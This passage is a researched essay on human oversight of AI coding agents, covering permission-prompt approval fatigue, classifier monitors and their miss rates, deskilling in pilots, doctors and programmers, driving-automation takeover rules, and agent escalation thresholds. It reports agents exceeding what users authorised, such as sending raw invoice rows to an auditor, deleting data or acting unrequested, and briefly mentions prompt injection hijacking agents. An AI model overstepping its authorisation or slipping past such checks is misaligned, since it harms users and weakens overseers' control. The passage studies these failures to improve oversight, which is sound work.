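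Some software practitioners report a similar lapse in their own attention. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and people probably overestimate their own care. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, habituation should cause the least harm when the stakes are most obvious.

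### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested this directly before it made auto mode, which uses an automated classifier, the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

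Anthropic reports that 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), so they would have added little as a second check.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but it explains little of the overall failure, because testers would still have missed about 83% if they had stayed as careful as they were at the start. They may have brought habits from earlier work, trusted the agent from the outset, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared.

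The decline could come from habituation, declining vigilance or both, because the number of prompts and the time spent working rise together. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, and people who click quickly tend to see more prompts, some of the decline may reflect differences between careful and careless testers.

### How far to trust 13.6%

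The testers had little reason to protect the code, because it wasn't theirs and they were working in an environment built for the study. Approving a destructive command there may even be sensible. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working on their own projects would probably do better than 13.6%, although we can't tell from the experiment how much better. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should, if anything, have made them more careful.

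Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was changing the default. It recorded the decisions, which helps, but an outside replication would be better. Willison finds it easy to believe that people stop checking when an agent asks for approval every few steps. He wants more independent confirmation of a separate claim in the same announcement, that auto mode resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file that hijack the agent).

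The most serious omission is the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands they refused. Someone who refused 13.6% of all requests at random would catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones without reading anything. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of dangerous requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

Here z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell dangerous requests from safe ones, and a higher d′ means they can tell them apart better. Refusing more requests of both kinds raises the catch rate but doesn't necessarily raise d′.

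Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

### People do better when they expect trouble

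None of the closest independent studies repeats Anthropic's design, but two report both kinds of error. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people outside the software industry supervising a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny commands under time pressure.

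| Study | Requests that were dangerous or unauthorised | Caught | Safe or required requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% | No overall rate, but 59% for one safe command |

People caught far more bad requests when such requests were common, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to frequency alone. Players in the game missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, so many people can recognise such a command when they are looking for one. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had no cue to look.

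Players caught some threats because they were suspicious of commands in general. They blocked three harmless commands between 43% and 59% of the time, and although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players also missed more threats towards the end of a run, which is consistent with approval fatigue, but Wauters points out that they may have been rushing to beat the clock.

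Hossain and colleagues show that a careful reviewer can fail because the approval prompt leaves out information they need. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and an ordinary prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

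Four groups of 20 people received different amounts of information. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 32.5% among people who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. It was 24.2% when the display also included the combined consequence, such as raw invoice rows going to the auditor.

People also refused more safe requests, 14.2% with the last display compared with 8.3% with the ordinary prompt. But d′ calculated from the pooled decisions rose from 1.26 to 1.77, so the extra information did help people distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the gain came from having the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, because the estimated difference from the full log was 7.9 percentage points and its 95% interval included zero.

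More information helps only if people read it. In Wauters's game, some harmful commands ran scripts with familiar names, and the log just above the prompt showed what each script did. Players missed 52.5% of these commands, compared with 28.4% of other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. Inattention is therefore a separate problem from missing information, though both can occur with the same prompt.

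### Does a 97% approval rate show inattention?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many are clicking by reflex. But it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which makes the high approval rate much weaker evidence of reflexive clicking.

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refuses only that prompt approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The actual rate of 97% is lower than both, presumably because people also refuse actions that are safe but unwanted. We can therefore learn almost nothing from an approval rate about how many dangerous commands people catch, so the experiment is much better evidence.

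Approving an unauthorised action isn't always a lapse of attention. In Yan's study, an agent asked for permission to phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had told it to. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually, 30 agreed to the call. They may well have read the request and liked the idea. Only 12 of them let the agent read their recent bank transactions. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect habit.

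People often arrange not to see commands, which is a stronger sign that they don't want to review them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. The reports aren't a representative sample, but in most of these 105 cases there was no prompt to overlook.

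*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that people would be more careful if agents asked less often. It compares a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, where routine requests use up the limited attention a reviewer needs for dangerous ones. That is plausible over a working day, but Yan's results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation.

Yan had a second group set standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it, or make the agent ask. These people saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. In a third group, a model filtered out eight of the safer actions and left people to decide on the other ten. They still approved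 46.1% of the unauthorised ones.

People who had forbidden a type of action never saw prompts for it, so the 66.8% comes partly from a more permissive group. Some participants also joined after random assignment had ended, and 18 prompts in about two minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Still, showing people fewer prompts didn't by itself make them check more closely.

### Harm in real sessions

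Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. These sessions at least involved people's own work, which the experiment did not.

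However, users chose which mode to work in. The engineer at Gusto who goes back to manual approval for production infrastructure is following Anthropic's advice for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, even if their reviewers are more careful.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they had flagged twice as many auto mode sessions, and all the additional ones were harmless, the share with serious harm would have halved even though the amount of serious harm was the same. The comparison is consistent with poor manual review, but it can't show that manual review caused the extra harm. To show that, Anthropic would need to assign the modes at random, or at least compare similar tasks and count harm across all sessions.

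### Plans and single commands

The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans probably deserve rejection more often, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure the difference in attention. A plan has many parts, any of which may be wrong or not what the user wanted, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes before the work begins.

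But the contrast suggests that people engage more readily when they can compare what they are approving with their own aims. The programmer moving the invoicing code can easily object to a plan that changes the date format, but has little basis for objecting to a command that runs a script with an unhelpful name. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of approval prompt in real products, a raw command on a single line, gives the reviewer the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give the most.

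A larger unit can be harder to check. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% of developers said that large changes or changes across several files were difficult to review. Someone who approves a plan also can't be sure what the agent will do, since agents skip many of the steps they plan. Reviewing only plans may catch a bad approach but miss a dangerous command that the plan never mentioned.

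Developers who carefully review an agent's finished code don't seem to take the same care with the actions that produced it. Among developers in that survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, which wasn't a significant difference. Among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that warning people about the risks would be enough, though it doesn't mean that knowing about them makes anyone careless.

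## Do people lose the skills they need to take over from agents?

Even an overseer who pays full attention can't take over work they no longer know how to do. Bainbridge expected automation to erode people's skills in this way. In aviation, pilots seem to keep much of their ability to handle the aircraft but lose some of their ability to think through the flight, which is closer to what an agent's overseer has to do. This is a narrower loss than the popular version of Bainbridge's argument, that pilots who rely on the autopilot forget how to fly.

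### Which skills faded in the cockpit

The distinction goes back to a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly by instruments alone and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These include remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is wrong.

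Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work for them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same split in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, and only two ever practised with all the automation off.

In the simulator, the pilots still flew fairly well by hand. While approaching the airport area without the autopilot or its guidance display, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. Those differences weren't statistically significant. They did worst in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when pilots in one of the two manual conditions strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

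The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Locating the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

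Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. The pilots lost track of where they were and what had to happen next. Nearly all of them could still work the old radio equipment, so forgetting how to use it doesn't explain the errors.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for three instrument systems, then made those systems fail. Almost every pilot noticed each problem, but they often didn't diagnose it. When the heading indicator failed, 15 pilots remarked on it, but only nine worked out what was wrong. When all the airspeed readings became false, as they had on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off. Eight pilots triggered it at least four times.

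About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, but some pilots may concentrate less well regardless of how long they have used automation. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation either, so the study can show which skills were weak but not how much each had declined.

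Pilots' manual skills may also be weaker than these results suggest. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the US standard for an airline pilot's certificate, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

Later work on cognitive skills supports the general pattern but makes the cause less clear. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) compared eight current airline pilots with 16 who hadn't flown an airliner for six months to two years. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more than planning, predicting and communicating. Knowledge of how the automated systems worked also faded more than knowledge of the basic flight controls and engines. But half of all the pilots struggled to program a holding pattern, and time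 away from flying didn't explain which ones, so someone who can't do a task hasn't necessarily lost the skill through lack of use.

Volz (2018) isolated the effect of automation in an experiment that Volz and Dorneich later published as *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*. Students with no experience of flight planning learned to calculate headings, flight times and fuel with a hand-held manual device. They then returned for five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 finished. One group always used the manual device, another alternated between it and a tablet that did the calculations, and a third used the tablet for the three middle sessions.

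| Group | Correct in first session | Correct in last session |
|---|---|---|
| Manual throughout | 73% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| Tablet in the middle sessions | 78% | 37% |

All three groups used the manual device in the first and last sessions. The tablet group's score fell significantly more than the manual group's, but the three groups' final scores didn't differ significantly. Almost all of the manual group's 23-point decline came in the first two weeks, perhaps because nobody told the students whether their answers were right. More than half of the tablet group's decline could therefore be ordinary forgetting by beginners. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people get little practice at mental work when a machine does it for them, but it can't show how quickly an expert would decline.

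### Does reviewing count as practice?

An agent's overseer needs almost no hand-eye skill. To take over the invoicing code, the programmer has to read unfamiliar changes, keep track of what is done, and diagnose a fault. These skills resemble the ones that faded in pilots. If the aviation findings apply to thinking in general, overseers may be more vulnerable to skill loss than pilots, because the hand-eye skills that pilots keep are of little use to overseers.

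But Mengelkoch and colleagues' pilots had stopped flying completely, whereas a programmer who reviews an agent's work still reads code and looks for mistakes. Casner and colleagues hoped that pilots who followed the automation closely would keep their cognitive skills, and the study's mind-wandering results are consistent with that. Reviewing probably helps people stay able to recognise bad code, but it gives them less practice at designing a solution from scratch or tracking down a fault, which a full handback is likely to require. Many developers also only skim what their agents produce, which must give them little practice at any of these skills.

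The condition behind the aviation findings therefore holds for people who delegate most of their work, and the mechanism probably applies to them too. The effect on people who oversee agents is largely unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors and programmers who used other kinds of AI.

That evidence covers several problems that people tend to group together as "deskilling". A person's skill may have faded, in which case they need practice to get it back. They may have learned the task badly because AI did the difficult parts, so they have no earlier skill to recover. Or they may have got used to help and stopped trying as hard, in which case their effort could return soon after the help ends. A single test without AI can't distinguish between these problems.

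### Doctors who went back to working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

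Before doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after they started, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so poor learning can't explain the result.

Whether the doctors had lost a skill is less clear. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. Osmani thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is similar, that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Both explanations are more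 about effort and attention than forgotten knowledge.

Other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Poland had also suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything that differed between the two periods.

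The results with AI switched on add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, which is also lower than the 28.4% before the AI arrived. If reliance on AI were the only change, we would expect detection with AI to be at least as good as before. The gap could be chance, but busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

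A Norwegian trial then tested doctors after the AI had gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
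|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors still seemed to do better than before, but most of that gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that deskilling may disappear after AI is removed. A temporary decline would fit a drop in effort better than a lasting loss of skill.

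However, the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall in detection rate to roughly 23%. AI hadn't improved their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. The AI also took over only a small part of a doctor's work, marking polyps on a screen, while a coding agent can take over nearly all of a programmer's.

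### Programmers who learned with AI

The evidence that people learn less with AI is somewhat stronger. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

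The group with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz and wasn't significantly faster. The quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, all of which an overseer needs. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code because they expect syntax details to matter less as AI improves. They think the group without the assistant learned more because its members had to resolve errors on their own.

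How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
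| Delegated all the coding | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started alone, then relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it debug their code repeatedly | 24% | 31 minutes |

The top row is encouraging for overseers, because the people in it also let the AI write the code. But only about 26 people had the assistant, so each average is based on just a few of them. Participants also chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn from the start.

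In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Without them, the AI users were 25% faster. He also argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. A programmer who learned 75% as much per task would learn the same amount overall by finishing a third more tasks, provided the extra tasks offered as much to learn. Still, Goedecke suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand. His criticism weakens the finding about speed but not the one about learning.

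An older experiment found no such effect. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had used an AI code generator did as well on tests without it as those who had not, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. They may have learned as much because they had to modify code by hand during the training, whereas people in Shen and Tamkin's study could delegate everything.

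Newer studies also suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase when they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. But people chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may be because those who were struggling asked more.

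*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. It searched their practice records for a pattern that might indicate AI was doing the practice for them. Users who showed more of this pattern generally improved more slowly, but those who had also reached elite contests did not. The study suggests that these contests, which prohibit AI, select people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. The study covered many more people than any experiment has, but it had to infer from their records how they used AI.

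None of these studies gave people an agent for months and then asked them to take over its work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Companies have records of what huge numbers of people produce with AI, but not of what the same people could do without it. Controlled experiments can measure that, but only for small groups over short periods. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and the available evidence doesn't support that claim.

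### People who never learned the task

Some people who use agents to write software never learned to program, so they have no programming skills to lose. Airlines have no equivalent, because every captain has learned to fly. Refresher practice can't make up for this missing training, and these users may not understand the agent's description of the problem.

Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as work in an unfamiliar programming language. Knowing one language well probably helps with another, but it may also make people overconfident about code they only half understand.

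Working with AI doesn't necessarily prevent beginners from becoming competent. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. Those trainees were also learning to do the whole procedure themselves, whereas someone who asks an agent for finished programs might do so for years without practising any part of programming.

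### Work that no overseer could do

Agents can also produce work that their overseers couldn't have done with any amount of practice. Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent to schedule 200 nurses so that everyone gets their leave and enough rest between shifts. The agent writes a program that finds a far better schedule than the manager could. The manager can check the schedule fairly easily, because a spreadsheet can show whether anyone has two shifts at once or too little rest. Repairing the program is harder, and if the agent stops before finishing it, the manager can't take over.

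In this case the overseer can still judge the new schedule, refuse it, or go back to last month's. They can do this useful part of their job without being able to take over the agent's, because a schedule is much easier to check than to create. This wouldn't work for a long security review, where the manager couldn't tell a thorough report from one that had missed the main weakness.

Conditional automation in cars is designed for drivers who can do what the system was doing. A person overseeing an AI agent may be unable to do the agent's task, even if they are skilled and well rested. The takeover experiments can't show how often this happens, because all their participants could already drive or fly.

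### Will people adapt?

Perhaps overseers don't need to keep all their old skills. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division, and a programmer who directs agents may need to be better at specifying and checking code than at writing it. On this view, testing people without AI measures skills that matter less every year.

This is partly right, but it doesn't fully answer the learning studies. Shen and Tamkin's quiz left out code writing, and people who had used AI still did worse on the skills they would need to check its work.

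The pilots Volz interviewed let software do the exact calculations and made their own rough estimates so that they would notice if a figure looked wrong. But they thought people should first learn to do the calculations by hand, to get a feel for the right answer. Lubold and colleagues found that estimation was among the skills that seemed to fade more easily. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can learn to check work, and stay good at it, without doing much of that work themselves. Nobody has tested this over a long period with agents.

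Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt in time, because agents are changing so fast. They also cite users' own reports of declining ability and brain recordings from people who wrote essays with AI, though brain recordings are weak evidence of whether someone can debug a program. The Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using the AI as they had before they started, which is some evidence that people keep their skills.

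To adapt, people also have to notice that they have a problem. Gillen's pilots thought their skills were still good when those skills were below the required standard, and Lubold and colleagues found that pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done. A programmer whose agent nearly always finishes the job has even fewer chances to notice. They may not discover that they can no longer trace a difficult fault until the agent fails to trace it too.

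## Can an agent judge when to hand over as reliably as a sensor-defined limit?

Skill and attention help only if the overseer learns that something is wrong. A car's takeover request provides that signal, but an agent often has to detect for itself that it needs help.

Agents can hand over as reliably as a car when software can measure the limit, such as a spending cap. They are less reliable when they must judge whether their own work is right, although the best recent models notice missing information far more often than those of early 2026.

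### Limits that engineers write down

An operational design domain is useful because engineers can turn much of it into automatic checks. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The regulation first came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt systems already approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving, so Regulation No. 157 may come to cover fewer new cars.

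A lane-keeping system may switch on only when several conditions all hold. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check, have no fault that affects safety, and have a working data recorder. Weather and road conditions must be suitable, and the road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. If any condition stops holding, the system must normally issue a takeover request at once.

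The timing of other requests depends on whether the system could have seen the event coming:

| Event | When the car must issue the request |
|---|---|
| Known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| Not known in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | As soon as the car detects it |
| A fault that stops the system from meeting the regulation | As soon as the car detects it |

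The car keeps driving while it waits. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds, and unless there is a severe fault, it must give the driver at least ten seconds before it starts its fallback manoeuvre.

The car must also check on the driver by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and if the driver still doesn't react, it issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. An agent that asks for approval usually has no comparable way to tell whether anyone is paying attention.

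Some of these checks are much simpler than others. A seat-belt sensor's reading is nearly certain, but to recognise roadworks the car has to interpret a scene, and a rule that it must respond when it detects them doesn't help if it fails to detect them. The regulation also requires manufacturers to build systems that recognise "all situations" in which they have to hand back control, but this requirement isn't evidence that their cars can do it. Much of the safety comes from limiting where the car can drive itself, since a car that does so only where pedestrians are banned rarely has to predict what a pedestrian will do.

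### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car was within its written limits. It was driving on a dry city street along a route Uber had mapped, at no more than 45 miles an hour, and Uber's rules allowed testing at night. The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip.

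The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and assigned pedestrians a likely destination only if they were near a crossing. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

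The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second because it was worried about false alarms. The operator got no alert during that second, and the design called for one only afterward, when about 0.2 seconds remained.

The software's failure was one of several causes of the crash. The operator, who was supposed to catch such failures, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

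The crash shows that a car can be within every written limit, report no fault, and still be unable to handle what is in front of it. No sensor reading marked the moment when this car's predictions went wrong. It was an experimental car on city streets, so we can't use the crash to estimate how often an approved motorway system misses a hazard.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to account for people crossing away from junctions. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Engineers can often fix a gap like this once they know about it, but they can't write a limit for a failure nobody has thought of.

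### Why most agent tasks have no such boundary

The agent on the invoicing project has no equivalent of the end of the motorway to tell it when to hand over. Suppose the programmer tells it that payment is due after 30 days but doesn't specify calendar or working days. The agent picks calendar days. The code runs, the tests pass, and the agent stays within its permissions. It has no reading to compare with a limit, because the right answer is in a contract that nobody gave it.

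A lane-keeping system does one task, so engineers can list the conditions that make it harder. An agent's tasks are open-ended, so for most of them the agent or monitoring software has to estimate the chance that a particular decision is wrong.

Narrow agents are an exception. An agent that only refunds orders under £50 from the past 30 days effectively has an operational design domain, because software can check the amount and date before each refund and pass any other request to a person.

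### How sure is sure enough?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the escalation threshold from two costs. Asking takes up a person's time whether or not the agent was right. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right, but an error has to be put right afterwards. If p is the probability that the agent is right, then:

average cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of an error

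The agent should ask when that is more than the cost of asking:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

Dividing by the cost of an error and rearranging gives the threshold. The agent should escalate when:

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

Suppose a question takes five minutes of the programmer's time and an error takes 20 minutes to repair. An error then takes four times as long as a question, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If the agent has an 80% chance of being right, acting leads to an average of four minutes of repair time, less than the five minutes a question takes, so it should go ahead. At 70%, the average is six minutes, so it should ask.

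Now suppose the agent is overconfident by 15 percentage points. It applies the rule correctly, but when it estimates a 75% chance of being right, the real chance is 60%. It therefore acts whenever its real chance is above 60%. At 60%, acting loses eight minutes on average, compared with five for asking.

The same overconfidence does more damage as errors become more expensive. At worst, the agent acts when this costs 1 + (cost ratio × overconfidence) times as much as asking:

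| Cost of an error relative to asking | Correct threshold | Effective threshold if 15 points overconfident | Worst average cost of acting, relative to asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 75% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 151 |

Irreversible actions belong near the bottom of this table, where the estimate has to be extremely accurate and is hard to check. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than once in a thousand decisions, a tester would need about 3,000 independent cases with no errors. Requiring approval for such actions, however confident the agent is, is usually more sensible.

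The formula also assumes that someone knows both costs and that the person always answers correctly. If the person may be wrong too, asking is worth less and the threshold falls.

### Eight models, eight thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of real decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had judged a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each scenario included a hint giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

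Every model escalated less when the hint gave a higher accuracy, but some escalated far more than others. The researchers calculated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For two models the estimated threshold was over 100%, which implies that these models would escalate more than half their decisions even if they were always right.

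Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. In this part of the study, nobody told the models how serious an error would be, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaces one model with another could unintentionally send its staff far more or far fewer questions.

The researchers then removed the hints and estimated each model's confidence from how often it still escalated. Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide these errors, as with GPT-5-mini, whose estimated confidence averaged 80% and accuracy 78%, but whose confidence in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Removing the hints may have changed the models' behaviour in other ways, so the exact gaps are less certain than the general pattern.

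Instructions helped when the models also had room to reason. With an error costing four times as much as a question, the models made the cheaper choice this often:

| What the model got | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

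Training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy given in the hint to calculate the expected cost. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

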